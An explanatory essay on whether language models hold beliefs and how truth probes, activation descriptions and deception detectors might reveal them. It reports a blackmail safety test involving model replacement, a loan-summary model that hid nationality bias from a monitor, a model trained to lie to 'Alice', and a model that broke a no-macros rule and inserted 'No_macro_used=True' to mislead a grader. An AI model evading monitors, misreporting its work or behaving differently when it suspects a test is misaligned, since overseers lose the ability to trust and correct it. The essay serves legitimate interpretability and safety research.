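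One important use is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. In a safety test at Anthropic, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it does not.

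Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that they can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the descriptions changed when its beliefs should have. They sampled 50 positions from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Conversations from tests scored higher than ordinary ones, and making the tests more realistic lowered the score. A verbalizer that only responded to test-like text would also pass these two checks. The researchers also steered the model's activations directly, and the score again moved as they expected. Only two of 50 ordinary programming conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.

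### What would make an internal state a belief?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein considered whether language models have beliefs and desires on two kinds of theory. Representational theories, like Fodor's, require internal states that carry information and help to produce actions, while interpretive theories, like Dennett's, require only the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that language models have internal representations, but that it is still unclear whether they have stable dispositions to act.

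A chatbot mostly produces text, so its actions give an interpreter less evidence than a person's do. But researchers have complete access to its internals. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Goldstein and Levinstein think this access makes the question of a model's beliefs easier for representational theories. Dennett might reply that two models with quite different internals could have the same beliefs, as Mary, Ruth and Sally do.

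Representational theories need a test for which internal states are beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions, which Friedman and Duede summarize. A system's beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect it to know the truth. They should fit together logically, so that the system doesn't accept both a claim and its opposite. The system should represent belief in the same way across different subjects. Finally, its beliefs should help produce its behavior.

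### Truth probes

Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. To train a truth probe, researchers give a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record its activations at one layer, and label each set of activations true or false. The probe's only input is these activations. In the simplest kind, training finds a weight for each activation, and the probe classifies a sentence as true if the weighted sum is above a threshold. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

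Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early probe of this kind in 2023 and reported average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed on sentences containing "not", even when the sentences concerned the same facts, so the probes had not detected a general representation of truth.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation. They found two directions in the activations that relate to truth. One separates true statements from false ones in general. The other reverses when a statement is negative, so it shows whether the statement would be true without the "not". Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that the general signal has a strength of 1 and the reversing signal a strength of 2:

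| Statement | True? | General signal | Reversing signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" can use the sum, which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, but it will get every negative statement wrong. A probe trained on all four kinds has to rely on the general signal, which is right each time. Bürger and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 94% with a classifier that used both directions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had also found that large enough models separate true statements from false ones along a line. By changing activations along that line, they could make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false.

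These results are good evidence that large models represent something close to truth, but it's harder to say exactly what. Friedman and Duede point out that the labels in such experiments may fit other concepts just as well, such as "widely believed by experts". Training a probe on geography doesn't separate that concept from truth, because experts are rarely wrong about facts such as which country Paris is in. To distinguish the two, researchers would need sentences that most experts are wrong about.

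Researchers' choice of concepts has affected their results before. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and then used probes to look for the positions of the pieces. Simple linear probes did badly when researchers labelled each square black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they worked well with the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Someone who tried only black and white could have concluded that the model stored the board in some complicated way.

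Friedman and Duede worry mainly that a state could meet most of the four conditions without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it for some purpose. When quoting a price, a builder might accept that every job will run over budget, without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another. Most truth probes read single sentences with nothing at stake, so they can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

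### What a deception detector would have to detect

Anyone trying to detect a model's lies must distinguish what it says from what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider detectors for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve a goal. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have enough.

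Some deceptive behaviour requires no beliefs about anybody's mind. A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog that wants to get into the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before, not because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs. Smith and colleagues want detectors to catch this last kind of deception.

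It can be hard to tell whether a language model is trying to deceive someone or only behaving in a way that looks like deception. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may be trying to make Alice believe something false, or her name may simply trigger a wrong answer. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some applicants, and the summaries could be the same in both cases.

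Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining after its owner has clearly stopped believing it, the whining is probably a habit. For the loan model, researchers might switch off the monitor, tell the model they have done so, and see whether it starts to mention nationality. Moving the bar an inch would test Dennett's mouse in the same way.

Role-play is a further complication. Chatbots are usually trained to be honest, so researchers who want examples of lying often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages it. The model then produces false statements, but perhaps only because it treats the situation as an instruction to play a part. Someone taking the intentional stance can predict the next few lines very well by ascribing to the character a wish to deceive. Predictions based on that wish may fail once the story ends, just as we would misjudge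 an actor if we expected him to be jealous after playing Othello. To decide which goals belong to the model rather than the character, we have to see which ones last when the character changes.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Suppose a model says one thing in a plain conversation and the opposite after reading a long prompt. The second answer is honest if the prompt changed what the model believes, but it may be a lie if the model still represents the first answer as true. Smith and colleagues found cases in which prompts seemed to alter a model's beliefs, so researchers can't label an answer deceptive just because the model contradicted it elsewhere. A person's beliefs are usually stable enough for us to ignore this possibility, and taking the intentional stance toward a chatbot leads us to assume its beliefs are just as stable.

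Smith and colleagues examine several ways round these problems. Researchers could ignore the model's intentions and look for statements it represents as false, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could use written reasoning to label the examples. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025 but possibly not for later ones. Researchers could also train models to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use, but the models' beliefs and motives would still be hard to establish. Finally, they could train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on complicated ones. But a habit and a plan may have little in common inside a network, so even a perfect detector of one might miss the other.

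### Behaviour first, or the inside first?

Smith and colleagues say that, in the worst case, there may be no definite fact about what a current model believes. A model might have several internal states that stop occurring together in unusual situations, rather than a single state that matches "believes p". Models seem to represent truth along at least two directions in their activations. Friedman and Duede add that some philosophers think human beliefs are also fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs.

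Friedman and Duede, inspired by Krakauer and colleagues' advice to neuroscientists, conclude that researchers should first study behaviour across many contexts and use tools that examine a model's internals as part of that work. For example, to find out whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it, researchers could vary the evidence while keeping the stakes the same, then do the reverse.

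The same approach applies to desires and intentions. On one account that Friedman and Duede discuss, a system that wants something tends to act to bring it about, notice information about it and attend to reasons for it. No single direction in a network's activations would show all of this. The evidence about intentions is also partial. Researchers can give a model a few examples of a task, average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it, and get a list of numbers, called a "function vector", that makes the model perform the task in other contexts. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that function vectors have some features of intentions, such as an abstract goal that many different actions could satisfy, but lack others.

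An internal state can be useful to researchers without being a belief in every respect. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it suspected that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated a question into English but left the answer in its original language. They didn't need to settle whether the model really believed anything about the user.

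Studying behaviour alone also works poorly when models recognize tests. A model that refrains from blackmailing Kyle because it thinks blackmail is wrong behaves the same as one that refrains because it suspects a test. Researchers could add more tests in more contexts, but the model might recognize those too. Internal evidence can help even if it is unreliable, because it can show which tests to distrust. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but that it considers these tools too unreliable to be its main defence.

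The two kinds of evidence are most useful when researchers have both for the same case. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The model gave no reason for the line in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader that the line might mislead. Researchers could test whether this was the reason by telling the model that nobody will grade the task and seeing whether the line disappears. If the line stayed, it might be a habit, or the model might not have believed them.
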